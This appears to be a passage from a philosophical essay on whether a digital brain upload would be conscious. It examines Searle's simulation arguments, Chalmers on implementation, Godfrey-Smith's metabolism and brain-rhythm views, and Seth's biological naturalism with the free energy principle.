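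Searle finds this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, because the appeal of strong AI was that the mind is to the brain as a program is to its hardware, so researchers could study the mind without knowing how brains work. He then imagines the man in the room operating an elaborate set of water pipes and valves, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to turn on and off, and the answers eventually come out of the pipes. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle takes it as obvious that the pipes don't either. If someone insists that the man and the pipes understand it jointly, Searle has the man memorise the layout and carry out all the "firings" in his imagination. He concludes that the brain simulator is "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it copies the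 formal structure of the firing but not the brain's ability to produce mental states.

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle applies the argument to feeling. He imagines a computer built from old beer cans, wires and windmills, with the cans arranged to match the brain's synapses. Someone bombards the cans with ping-pong balls in the pattern that a neurotransmitter follows when a person takes cocaine. Searle says no neurobiologist seriously believes the cans would feel high.

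Both stories rely on how hard it is to believe that plumbing or rubbish could have a mind, and it's fair to ask how much weight that intuition deserves. A human brain has about a hundred trillion synapses. With one valve for each synapse, a man turning one valve every second would need about three million years to turn them all once. Nobody has experience of such a system, and our common sense about pipes comes from household plumbing. Brain tissue would also seem unlikely to produce a mind if we didn't have brains ourselves. Still, computational functionalists can't simply dismiss the example. They have to accept that a set of pipes running the right program would be conscious, however slowly it ran.

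Searle admits that a body would change our reactions. If a robot's computer brain copied every human synapse and the robot behaved just like a person, we couldn't help crediting it with a mind. He thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained everything it did. An upload's relatives would know about the program from the start, but they would also be talking to someone with the memories and jokes of a person they loved, so they probably wouldn't find it so easy to stop.

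Almond asked Searle about a computer model made by scanning a human brain, down to the atoms if necessary. Searle replied that even a simulation accurate to the last subatomic particle would still be only a simulation. He also accepted that a machine might in principle behave exactly like a human being without any mental life, though he suspected this might be impossible in practice. He therefore belongs with the biological theorists who think an upload could lose consciousness without anyone noticing.

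### The argument in steps

These stories rest on an argument about causes, which Searle set out in 1990 as a series of axioms and conclusions. Applied to a digital upload, it goes roughly like this.

1. A program is purely formal. It consists of rules for manipulating symbols, and any physical thing can serve as a symbol.
2. A program therefore doesn't fix the causal powers of the machine that runs it. The same program can run on chips, pipes or beer cans, which have very different powers.
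3. Brains cause consciousness through their causal powers.
4. Anything else that causes consciousness must have powers at least equivalent to those.
5. Therefore running a program, even an exact simulation of a brain, is not enough by itself to cause consciousness.

Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books that it is a tautology that anything else that causes a mind must share the brain's power to do so. For example, an aeroplane doesn't need feathers to fly, but it does need to share a bird's power to overcome gravity.

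The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the other steps. Chips and pipes differ in many of their causal powers, but all machines running the same program share the power to move from one state to the next in the order the program specifies. If brains cause consciousness through a power of this kind, every machine that runs the simulation has it too. Searle needs the extra premise that consciousness depends on more than the right sequence of states. In the 1990 article, he uses the Chinese room to support the corresponding premise about meaning, but for consciousness he relies mostly on comparisons with other biological processes.

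Even with the extra premise, the conclusion is only that the program isn't enough by itself. The chips running it also have causal powers. Searle remarks that his computers give off heat and a humming noise, and he grants that there is no logical reason why they couldn't also give off consciousness, but he thinks the idea is scientifically out of the question. His argument implies that an upload would feel nothing only if we add this judgement about hardware.

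Searle's argument doesn't assume Saad's biological requirement. He never claims that consciousness needs living cells, and he calls the question of whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs".

### Simulation and duplication

Searle readily accepts that computers can simulate brains, and *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* puts the brain in the same class as the weather and the New York stock market. But he insists that a simulation only models a process, while a duplicate has the same effects. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, he writes, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. A program can model the digestion of a pizza molecule by molecule, but it can't digest one. An artificial heart is a duplicate because it pumps blood. In a passage quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*,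 Searle says that computer models were useful in constructing artificial hearts, but that such a model is not a working heart.

Searle's term "simulation" also covers what Zanichelli and colleagues call emulation, because even an emulation reproduces the brain's dynamics only as changing values in a computer's memory.

People who would reject the idea that a simulated stomach digests food still believe that a simulated brain would have a mind. Searle blames a leftover dualism. If the mind is a program, he argues, it has no essential connection with the brain or any other particular kind of matter, which is close to what Descartes thought. The charge seems unfair to most functionalists, who think that a mind always needs some physical system, though not one special kind. Similarly, someone can accept that a paperback and an ebook contain the same novel without being a dualist about novels.

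The rain and pizza examples show that simulating something doesn't always produce it. Whether this applies to consciousness depends on what consciousness is. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth notes that we can model things computationally without their being computational, and gives digestion, metabolism and the circulation of blood as functions that necessarily involve particular material properties. He argues that an ordinary digital machine could be conscious only if computational functionalism were true. On this view, a simulation is guaranteed to produce what it simulates only if the thing simulated is itself computational. This claim is more modest than Searle's and easier to defend. It doesn't imply that an upload would feel nothing, but it does mean that the accuracy of the simulation alone can't establish that the upload is conscious.

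Defenders of uploading sometimes reply that simulated rain is wet for someone inside the simulation. If the simulation is good enough, a simulated man will complain about getting wet, but the rain feels wet to him only if he feels anything, which is the question at issue. The reply does expose a weakness in Searle's example, though. We stay dry because the simulated storm's effects never leave the computer, and we would notice if they did, but an upload's experiences, like other people's, wouldn't have to reach us in order to exist.

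### Whether a calculator adds

Some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A button-by-button simulation of a pocket calculator gives the sum of 7 and 5 just as the plastic calculator does, and it seems perverse to say that it only simulates addition. Searle seems to have assumed that consciousness isn't like addition when he chose rainstorms and stomachs as his examples.

Searle replies that even a plastic calculator adds only relative to us. He told Almond that when he consciously adds one and one, he really is carrying out a computation, whatever anyone thinks. When he types the same sum into a calculator, the device itself only undergoes a series of electrical changes, which count as addition because people interpret them that way. Similarly, a banknote is worth something only as long as people treat it as money. A toothache, however, doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Searle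 concludes that consciousness can't consist in computation, and that strong AI is incoherent rather than false.

He sometimes illustrated this with the wall in front of him. On some definitions of computation, a complicated enough object contains some pattern of molecular movement that matches any given program, so the wall is running a word processor. In the interview he says this isn't a serious problem, because we can require that a machine's states cause one another in the right way. But this concession weakens his reply about the calculator. People decide that a certain shape on the display means 12, but which electrical state causes which doesn't depend on them. A functionalist can give up the claim that the calculator's states mean numbers and say that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes.

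### The causal structure of a running program

Chalmers works out this response in detail in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). He holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

A turnstile can be described formally as having two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it if it is locked, a push locks it if it is unlocked, and otherwise its state stays the same. A machine implements this computation if we can match its physical states and inputs to the formal ones so that every rule holds as a matter of cause and effect. If *f* is this matching, then for each rule (S, I) → (S′, O′), being in a state *s* with *f*(*s*) = S and receiving an input *i* with *f*(*i*) = I must reliably cause the machine to enter a state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′)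 = S′ and produce an output *o*′ with *f*(*o*′) = O′.

A brain has many parts changing at once, so Chalmers describes complex systems by listing the state of each part, and he suggests that each item on the list should correspond to a separate region of the machine. Under these conditions, a system with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states, must be set up to make the right transition from every one of its 10^1000 possible overall states. He calculates that the chance of an arbitrary set of states doing this is less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000), so the wall is almost certainly not running a word processor.

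This bears on step 2 of Searle's argument. A list of rules in a drawer has no interesting causal powers, but a machine that runs them must have a particular causal structure, and in a good brain simulation that structure mirrors the one among the neurons. Chalmers agrees with Searle that a computer might have the same causal pattern as a stomach without digesting anything, because the pattern isn't what makes a process digestion. Similarly, a computer can go through all the states of a turnstile without blocking anyone's way. But Chalmers thinks having a mind is an *organisational invariant*, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of causal organisation, so any system with the same pattern has a mind too.

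Searle holds that the only power symbols have, as symbols, is to cause the next step in the program when the machine is running. Chalmers could accept this and add that a mind needs only the right steps causing one another in the right way. They disagree about whether consciousness is an organisational invariant, and no analysis of computation will settle that. Chalmers's best-known argument that it is one concerns the gradual replacement of neurons.

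### Which powers matter

Searle never identifies the powers through which brains cause consciousness. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, whose review had prompted Searle's letter to The New York Review of Books, pressed him on this in a reply. Searle denies that a computer would lack consciousness because it has transistors where we have neurons, but he also denies that consciousness depends on how the units behave and are arranged. Maynard Smith asked what else it could depend on.

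Searle could answer that consciousness depends on the physical effects neurons have on one another, some of which other materials might also be able to produce. He treats which materials could produce consciousness as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. This is reasonable up to a point. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone identified the ingredient responsible, but at that stage they couldn't have known which other plants lacked it. Similarly, if nobody knows which of the brain's powers produce consciousness, it's hard to see how Searle can be so sure that a computer lacks them.

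Searle's own summary of the neuroscience makes his claim harder to defend. *The Problem of Consciousness* says that, as far as we know, varying rates of neuron firing in different neural architectures cause all the variety of our conscious life. A good digital upload copies both the firing rates and the architecture. If the difference between tasting coffee and hearing a bell comes down to which neurons fire and how fast, perhaps the difference between experience and no experience does too. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because firing rates and architecture could determine which experiences a brain has without being enough to produce experience, just as a signal determines which tune a radio plays but can't make it play without power.

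The philosopher John Haugeland considered one candidate for the causal powers Searle has in mind, the power of neurons to stimulate one another. He imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that keeps neurotransmitters from affecting them. A tiny demon sees which neurons would have fired and sets them off by hand, and she goes on speaking perfect Chinese. If Searle says that her understanding disappeared when the demon took over, the power he has in mind makes no difference to anything she says or does. A defender of Searle could reply that her neurons keep their important powers and only need some help, but would then have to say how much the demon could take over before her understanding was gone.

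### What Searle's view implies for each procedure

Searle thought that a digital upload would not be conscious, however detailed the simulation. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has since argued against uploading on the grounds that Searle might be right, an argument he calls Searle's wager.

Searle thinks a living copy would be conscious if its nervous system were enough like ours. He says a man-made machine with neurons, axons and dendrites could obviously think, because if we can exactly duplicate the causes, we can duplicate the effects.

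Searle rejects digital uploads, but he doesn't think consciousness requires living tissue. An artificial heart can pump blood, and he told Almond that there is no logical or philosophical obstacle to using completely different materials to build an artificial brain that causes consciousness. Someone who hoped to outlive their body could therefore agree with all of his arguments and look for a machine that has the brain's causal powers. But until scientists discover which powers those are, nobody could tell whether a particular machine has them.

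On Searle's view, gradually replacing neurons would preserve consciousness if the new parts had all the relevant causal powers of neurons, whatever their material. If an outside computer gradually took over the neurons' work, he would expect consciousness to be gone by the end. A silicon circuit in the skull that sends real electrical pulses to its neighbours is harder to classify. Unlike a simulated neuron, it stimulates other cells, but Searle's theory doesn't specify whether that is the power that produces consciousness.

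## Peter Godfrey-Smith on metabolism and large-scale brain activity

Searle never said which of the brain's causal powers produce consciousness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed two candidates: metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing keeps itself going, and the electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of a brain. A digital upload would represent both only as numbers in a program.

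### From molecules to experience

Godfrey-Smith makes the case for metabolism in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). He is a materialist, and he thinks the step from matter to feeling looks less impossible if we break it into smaller ones. He divides it roughly into three.

1. Living activity arises from physical processes at the scale of molecules.
2. Simple forms of cognition arise from living activity.
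3. Experience arises from richer cognition in creatures that have a metabolism.

The first step concerns what happens inside a cell, in water and at a scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, so everything shakes and drifts without any outside source of power. The biophysicist Peter Hoffmann calls this a molecular storm. Its forces are much stronger than any that the working parts of a cell can exert, so these parts bias the motion rather than overpower it. With that bias, a vast number of mostly pointless movements add up to a finished protein, much as a one-way turnstile gradually lets a milling crowd out without anyone steering it.

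Godfrey-Smith uses this picture against an argument of Leibniz's. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine, as if it were a mill, and finding only parts that push one another and nothing to explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a living cell is very unlike a mill, so our intuitions about mills are a poor guide to what living matter can do. That seems right, but the reply applies to computers too, since nobody has trained intuitions about billions of transistors either.

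The second step starts with bacteria. *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it now with those of a few seconds ago. It swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith calls this proto-cognition, meaning roughly that the cell senses events and responds in ways that help to keep it alive. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it doesn't control its own boundaries or maintain a metabolism. He concludes that the bacterium has a point of view in a richer sense than the camera does, and is a subject in a minimal sense. He isn't sure how closely metabolism and proto-cognition are linked. Even *Mycoplasma*, among the simplest known bacteria, adjust their metabolism to outside events, but he allows that some organism may once have lived without proto-cognition.

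Godfrey-Smith doesn't entirely dismiss biopsychism, the view that even bacteria feel something, but he works with a more cautious view. On this view, being a minimal subject isn't enough for experience, which also needs richer kinds of sensing and action. Animals developed these after nervous systems appeared, perhaps 700 million years ago. They did so especially in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, when animals with eyes, legs and claws started to hunt one another. He thinks experience probably developed gradually, without a first moment.

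The third step is the weakest as a case against uploads. It gives a believable history of how experience arose in living things, but it doesn't show that experience can't arise elsewhere. Echolocation, for example, also evolved in creatures with metabolisms, but submarines can locate objects by their echoes without having a metabolism.

There is a rival account of how experience evolved. People can use some visual information to guide their hands without any experience of seeing it, which suggests that experience depends on a special style of processing that may have appeared late. If so, metabolism is just part of the background, and an upload might copy that style of processing. Godfrey-Smith answers that the late developments may have transformed experience without creating it. Sudden pain and the feeling of not having enough air interrupt our thinking, and they don't seem to need much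 sophisticated processing.

### The same function in finer detail

Godfrey-Smith presents his view as a kind of functionalism. He says that an ordinary computer would not do everything a brain does, not that a machine could do all of it and still feel nothing because it was made of the wrong material. Dung therefore classes this as a "biological function" view, in contrast to "biological substrate" views, which require a particular material.

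Godfrey-Smith's argument depends on how finely we describe what a system does. A robot and a person can both learn, and he thinks the robot really learns, whereas Searle would call it a simulation of learning. But the robot and the person learn in different ways, and the differences extend to what each cell does. He thinks these details matter more to experience than most functionalists suppose.

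One objection is that metabolism only keeps the brain running, as the heart does, and nobody thinks that people with mechanical hearts have stopped having experiences. Godfrey-Smith replies that metabolism and information processing overlap in the brain. Neurons, blood vessels and supporting cells all release and absorb small molecules such as nitric oxide, which drift through the tissue and change how synapses adapt. A neuron's own activity also changes it, so it responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus, whereas engineers design chips to change as little as possible with ordinary use.

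This is a good reason to think a simulation of neurons firing would leave out part of what a brain does. It is a weaker objection to a more detailed upload, which could also calculate where the nitric oxide goes. To rule out that upload, Godfrey-Smith has to explain why calculating a process isn't enough, which he does mainly when he discusses rhythms.

In 2016, Godfrey-Smith argued that there is no reason to think a conventional AI system could have experience relevantly similar to ours, but he deliberately avoided claiming that it would have none.

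### How brain rhythms work

Godfrey-Smith (2023) discusses the second candidate in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, an online talk to a research programme at New York University. He distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. One is the network of signals passing between cells. The other is slower and more diffuse, and includes the rhythms popularly known as brain waves.

Each neuron has a voltage across its membrane, which changes as charged particles (ions) flow in and out. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires. Below the threshold it still rises and falls, and when many cells do this in step, their small currents add up to a signal that an EEG machine can record through electrodes on the scalp. The rhythm also affects firing, because a neuron that is already close to its threshold needs less input to fire. A shared rhythm can therefore help neurons in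 distant parts of the brain fire together.

The currents also produce electric fields around the cells. Hunt and Jones's *Fields or firings?* compares the usual theory that consciousness depends on patterns of firing with the hypothesis that it depends on these fields. A field can reach a neighbouring neuron without crossing a synapse. In slices of animal brain, fields about as weak as the brain's own can change when neurons fire, but it is much less clear how much this matters in a living brain.

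Neuroscientists agree that the rhythms exist and that they change with a person's state, for example between sleep and waking, under anaesthesia, and between relaxing and concentrating. Whether the rhythms do anything important is far more controversial. Godfrey-Smith told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most of this activity doesn't seem to be just the sum of many neurons firing, but he warned that the point is disputed. Even if he is right, firing and the rest of this activity aren't cleanly separate, since much of the current below the firing threshold comes from signals arriving at synapses.

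The best-known theory linking rhythms to consciousness concerns fast "gamma" oscillations. Francis Crick and others thought these oscillations bind the colour and shape of an object into a single visual experience. In a more recent essay, *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), Godfrey-Smith calls this link very controversial, but he keeps the general idea that rhythms might organise and unify what the network does.

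### Flies and jellyfish

Much of his evidence comes from studies of small animals, particularly those from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory at the University of Queensland. In a 2003 experiment, van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded two responses in its brain, a slow wave and a "beta" rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second. The beta response changed when the researchers associated the shape with a reward and became much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state, while the slow wave didn't change in either case. The beta rhythm therefore seemed to follow the fly's attention, not just the light reaching its eyes.

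In 2020, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues took this further by showing flies two objects that flickered at different rates. When a fly attends to an object, the object's flicker rate shows up in the fly's brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The researchers associated the smaller object with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. The flies then attended to the smaller object more often, and their beta rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

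Godfrey-Smith points out that a fly has no cortex and that its brain is arranged quite differently from ours. Yet rhythms of brain activity change with attention and sleep in flies, bees and octopuses much as they do in people. He suggests that evolution can change a brain's architecture a great deal while these features of nervous activity stay the same and serve similar functions.

The evidence is interesting but indirect. Grabowska's team changed what the fly found rewarding, and both its attention and the rhythm changed. Godfrey-Smith says it would be more convincing to change the rhythm directly and see whether attention followed. Attention also isn't the same as consciousness, and nobody knows whether flies are conscious.

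Jellyfish-like animals may even count against Godfrey-Smith, because they have simple rhythms too and are probably not conscious. *Biology of brain waves* (Bullock 2002) surveys such electrical activity across many of the major animal groups. If nearly every nervous system oscillates, oscillation may just be something nervous systems do. Godfrey-Smith can reply that he never took rhythms to be sufficient for consciousness. On his view, a conscious creature also needs a perspective on the world, which comes from how its senses, actions and internal processing fit together.

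### Whether the rhythms are only a hum

Godfrey-Smith takes seriously the possibility that brain rhythms are a by-product with no function, like the hum of an old computer. Pendulum clocks can synchronize with one another, and nobody thinks this helps them tell the time. The rhythms might instead have a modest use, such as keeping brain activity under control. In that case they would help a person think and feel without being part of the thinking or feeling.

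Godfrey-Smith's best evidence that large-scale brain rhythms are more than a by-product is that researchers have improved people's performance on memory tasks by using an electrical device on the scalp to make a certain slow rhythm more synchronised. But the device acts on the neurons that produce the rhythm, so it is hard to know whether the rhythm itself made the difference. Better memory is also compatible with the rhythm having only a modest use.

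His second, more speculative argument starts from what experience is like. A person may be attending to a conversation while also being slightly hungry, in a good mood, and aware of traffic outside. All of this contributes to how things feel overall, which he calls an experiential profile. A large-scale pattern of brain activity seems to him well suited to explaining this, because many influences modify the pattern at once. He thinks Block's suggestion about electrochemical signalling makes sense as a way to design a brain but doesn't obviously help to explain experience.

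This is a fair criticism of Block, but the resemblance doesn't establish much. The weather in a valley also has one overall state, which sun, wind and hills all affect at once, and so does a large enough computer program.

Block objected that modern electric lights and the like constantly expose us to flicker at various frequencies, which might be expected to disturb the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms matter so much to consciousness, he asked, why doesn't flicker have obvious effects on experience? In the written version of the talk, Godfrey-Smith replies, "Good question."

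### What happens inside the computer

Suppose an upload is relaxing, and the program correctly calculates the slow rhythm this would have produced in the person's brain. In the brain, ions would have flowed back and forth across billions of membranes, whereas in the computer, stored numbers rise and fall. The chips also have currents and fields, but their layout depends on where the machine stores each number, and the numbers for two neighbouring neurons may be in different racks. A clock signal keeps each chip's circuits in step, but this rhythm doesn't slow when the simulated person relaxes.

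The same goes for metabolism. The program might track the glucose in every simulated cell, and a simulated neuron that ran out would stop firing. But the computer is still like the camera in this respect, because it runs on mains electricity and nothing the simulated cells do keeps it running.

Godfrey-Smith's distinction between representing a rhythm and having one resembles Searle's distinction between simulation and duplication, but he applies it less widely. He thinks a computer can give the network of firing neurons a kind of physical reality in its hardware, but can only represent the rhythms. It's not obvious why networks and rhythms should differ in this way. A simulated firing is also just a change in stored numbers. If those changes amount to a real network because they cause one another in the right pattern, as Chalmers would say, then changes in the simulated voltages ought to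 amount to a real rhythm for the same reason.

A defender of Godfrey-Smith could answer that a network is defined by what affects what, whereas a brain rhythm is a physical process spread out in space, like a wave in a pond. That is a natural view of waves, but it makes consciousness depend on a particular kind of physical process as well as on what affects what, so it is less functionalist than the view he started with. He might not mind much, since he wrote in 2016 that his position and Block's may not differ greatly.

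### Building a chip with rhythms

Godfrey-Smith doesn't rule out artificial hardware with the right activity. He says in the 2026 essay that the sizes and shapes of its parts would have to affect how its rhythms kept going, and that the units of its network would need something like cell membranes. As far as he knows, nobody has such hardware now.

Godfrey-Smith doesn't say how closely a system must resemble a brain. Engineers could surround an ordinary computer with electrodes that reproduce the upload's calculated brain waves as a real electric field. Susan Pockett's theory in *The Nature of Consciousness* implies that the right patterns in an electromagnetic field are conscious whatever generates them, so on her view this might be enough. It wouldn't be enough for Godfrey-Smith, because the field would have no effect on the simulated network. If the engineers also measured the field and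 fed the readings back into the program, a physically real rhythm would influence the simulated firing. He would probably still call this too unlike a brain, but his theory doesn't yet explain which of the remaining differences matters.

### How far he commits himself

Godfrey-Smith's most direct remarks on uploading are in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said he doesn't think there will ever be "digital minds", because digital systems lack too many features of nervous systems. He was fairly confident that people who discuss uploading ignore a lot that is probably important to experience. He was much less sure about what engineers might eventually build from other materials, and didn't want to rule out a wholly artificial mind.

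The magazine IAI News presented Godfrey-Smith's view more strongly than he does. It published his 2026 essay as *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, with an introduction suggesting that perhaps only living brains can be conscious. In the essay, he says that a system with the right rhythms "might not be fully alive", and he calls the rhythms part of the story. He mentions the goal-directedness of individual cells as another possible part. He also welcomes Anil Seth's biological naturalism, though in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025) he doubts that prediction deserves the central role Seth gives it.

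He therefore isn't clearly committed to the biological requirement that Saad describes. His two candidates imply different requirements. According to the 2016 paper, a machine with experience like ours would have to reproduce living activity, perhaps artificially. According to the 2023 talk, it might not have to be alive or contain the same materials as flies and people. An artificial brain with real rhythms but no metabolism would meet the 2023 standard but not the 2016 one.

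### The three procedures

Godfrey-Smith expects a digital upload on ordinary hardware not to have a mind. He also denies that it would behave exactly as the person did, because many fine details of timing and internal processing would differ. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel tentatively places him among the theorists who think that computers can't match the broad abilities of a conscious animal. That doesn't fit him very well, because he accepts that robots can perceive and learn in a broad sense, and he suggests in the 2026 essay that biology may matter much more to feeling than to intelligence. The differences in behaviour he predicts could be only milliseconds long, which would be little help in judging whether an upload felt anything.

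A living copy would have both a metabolism and real rhythms, so if its cells worked as ours do, neither strand of Godfrey-Smith's argument gives any reason to doubt that it would be conscious. He also thinks that neural organoids could raise practical problems quite soon. In his 2024 *Living On Earth, Online Notes*, which accompany one of his books, he cites a 2021 study that identified oscillations in human organoids.

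Godfrey-Smith thinks the result of gradually replacing a brain's neurons depends on the replacement parts. He told 80,000 Hours that people usually imagine a relay, a device that adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't. If relays replaced all the neurons, the brain's large-scale rhythms would disappear and it would work differently, so he rejects the usual argument that experience would survive. He leaves open whether engineers could make a part that did everything a neuron does, including leaking ions and affecting the cells around it. He also doubts that there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, so with relays there might be no particular neuron whose replacement ended the person's experience.

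## Anil Seth's view that only living systems are conscious

Godfrey-Smith gives reasons to think metabolism matters to experience, but he allows that a machine with the right rhythms might be conscious without being fully alive. Anil Seth holds that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. His article on this appeared online in April 2025 as an accepted manuscript in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The journal publishes commentaries alongside its main articles, and several commentators have released theirs separately.

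Seth mentions uploading only in passing. He lists the hope of living for ever in "the pristine circuits of some future supercomputer" among the motives that make people too ready to believe in conscious machines. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a post in the newsletter Meditations on Digital Minds, calls this uncharitable speculation, and points out that people also have motives for denying that machines are conscious, such as wanting to go on using them as tools. Neither set of motives is evidence about whether an upload would be conscious, but Seth's main argument does bear on that question, because it applies to anything that runs on an ordinary digital computer.

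### What Seth claims

Seth thinks that only living things are conscious, but he doesn't endorse biopsychism, the view that all of them are. He compares life to wind and consciousness to a storm, since there can be wind without a storm. He doesn't say which living things are conscious, suggesting only that some may not need to combine many kinds of information about their bodies and surroundings to survive.

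He also rejects the idea that only carbon-based life can be conscious. A creature with a quite different chemistry might be conscious if it were alive. But he defers the question of what counts as living, so it is hard to know which machines his view excludes.

The claim that consciousness is connected with life has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that nobody can understand human consciousness without taking into account that humans are living organisms. This could be true even if uploads were conscious, because being alive could help explain human consciousness without being necessary for all consciousness. The stronger version is that consciousness itself depends on living material. Seth considers the weaker version easier to defend, but only the stronger one counts against uploads being conscious.

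### Perception as prediction

Seth's argument starts from predictive processing, a family of theories about how brains perceive. In these theories, the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive. The predictions pass from higher levels of the brain to lower ones, and the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual signals, passes back up. The brain adjusts its predictions until the error is small.

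The result is what neuroscientists call the brain's "best guess" about what is causing the signals. This guess is a pattern of neural activity that represents probabilities, and nobody makes it deliberately. In a dark bedroom, the best guess about a coat on a door may be that it is a man, so the person sees a man. When someone turns on the light, the error rises sharply, the guess changes, and the person sees a coat. Seth thinks the content of these guesses is what we consciously perceive, and he calls perception a "controlled hallucination".

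A person can also reduce the error by changing the signals, for instance by walking over and touching the coat. Theorists call this active inference.

Seth then applies the same idea to the inside of the body. The brain also predicts the signals it receives about heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, mostly to control these conditions. A prediction of normal body temperature works like the setting on a thermostat. When the readings differ from it, the body sweats or shivers until they match. These settings can change as needed. For example, blood pressure rises briefly as we stand up, which keeps us from fainting.

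Seth uses this difference in purpose to explain why emotions feel so unlike sights. Visual predictions are for finding out what is there, so visual experience presents objects in space. Predictions about the body are for keeping it alive, so the experiences that go with them feel good or bad. He also suggests that a basic, shapeless feeling of being alive may lie beneath all our other experiences. The newsletter post dismisses this idea as nonsense. At the least, it is hard to see how anyone could check for a feeling that is present whenever a person is conscious.

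This is an appealing explanation of why human experience is the way it is, but so far it gives no reason to think that an upload would feel nothing. Many programs already make predictions and correct them. Seth calls such algorithms "pale shadows" of what happens in a living brain. To justify that, he needs to show that the brain's predicting can't be separated from the life of the cells that do it.

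### Cells that rebuild themselves

A living cell continually makes its own parts, and those parts maintain the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars, not factories. A computer isn't autopoietic either, because it doesn't make its own transistors.

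So each neuron needs to stay alive, as the whole animal does. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, according to which some seemingly spontaneous firing protects neurons from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. If so, the spikes that send signals to other cells also help maintain the cell that fires them.

A detailed upload could simulate these compounds too, as with nitric oxide in Godfrey-Smith's example. The study gives a reason to think that the chemistry affects the firing, but no reason to think that experience needs the chemistry for anything else.

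Seth suggests a way to find out how much detail matters. A description of a system is *informationally closed* if knowing the finer details wouldn't improve predictions at the level of the description. Programmers can ignore the voltages in a chip because engineers designed computers to be closed in this way. Brains weren't designed to be closed, and may be partly or wholly open. If researchers found that patterns of firing were closed, an upload that reproduced the firing would leave out nothing that helps to predict the firing. This would be useful to know before paying for a scan, although the researchers would have measured firing and not experience.

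### Free energy

Seth connects prediction with self-production through neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. The principle starts from the fact that living things have to resist falling apart. The matter in a mouse could be arranged in far more ways that would leave it dead than alive, so the mouse survives only by keeping to a narrow range of states, in which it is neither frozen nor dried out.

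In the language of the theory, a living thing has to avoid sensory signals that are improbable for a creature of its kind. The technical measure of how improbable a signal is, *surprisal*, is the negative logarithm of its probability. Its average over the long run is entropy, a measure of disorder. An organism can't work out surprisal directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of its signals. It can instead reduce a quantity that is never less than surprisal, called *variational free energy*. In words, this is how improbable the signals are, plus how far the current guess about their causes is from the best guess those signals allow:

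F = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)]

Here s is the sensory signal and x is its possible cause. The probabilities p belong to the organism's model of its world and body, and q(x) is its current guess about x. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much that guess differs from p(x | s), the guess that the model and the signal support. D is zero when the two match and is never negative, so F can't fall below the surprisal. F also has a form that uses only the model and the current guess, so an organism could reduce it without knowing the surprisal.

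Suppose a lizard's model gives a heat signal from its skin a probability of 0.1. When the signal arrives, the surprisal is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Suppose also that, under the model, the signal implies an 80% chance that the lizard's whole body is overheating and a 20% chance that only its skin is warm, but the lizard's current guess is 50% for each. The mismatch adds about 0.22, so F is about 2.53. Correcting the guess, which corresponds to perception, removes the 0.22. To lower F further, the lizard has to change the signal. It moves into the shade, which corresponds to action and keeps it from dangerously overheating. If the model gives the absence of a heat signal a probability of 0.9, F then drops to about 0.11 with an accurate guess.

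Under some simplifying assumptions, such as that all the probabilities follow bell curves, an organism that reduces its prediction errors thereby reduces free energy. Seth therefore sees one process at every level of an organism, so that a person who recognises a coat and a cell that maintains its membrane are both reducing free energy. He concludes that minimising free energy in metabolism and minimising it in perception may be, in some physical sense, the same thing. If he is right, it would be impossible to copy someone's perception without also copying their metabolism.

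### Where the chain may break

One disputed link is between two meanings of "free energy". In thermodynamics, free energy is the energy available to do work, measured in joules. Variational free energy is a number calculated from probabilities. Seth points to results that connect the two, including Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. He acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what the connection means. The results he cites also don't obviously favour brains over computers. Landauer's principle applies to every machine that erases information, including a data centre running an upload.

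The free energy principle is controversial, particularly in its larger claims. Its boldest supporters hold that everything living things do serves to minimise surprise. Godfrey-Smith accepts that prediction may explain perception in complex animals, but he thinks this bolder idea is wrong about action. His example is the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all its life in a den ambushing passing prey. Staying there another day is the least surprising thing it could do. But females won't come to the den, so a male that never risks going outside leaves no offspring.

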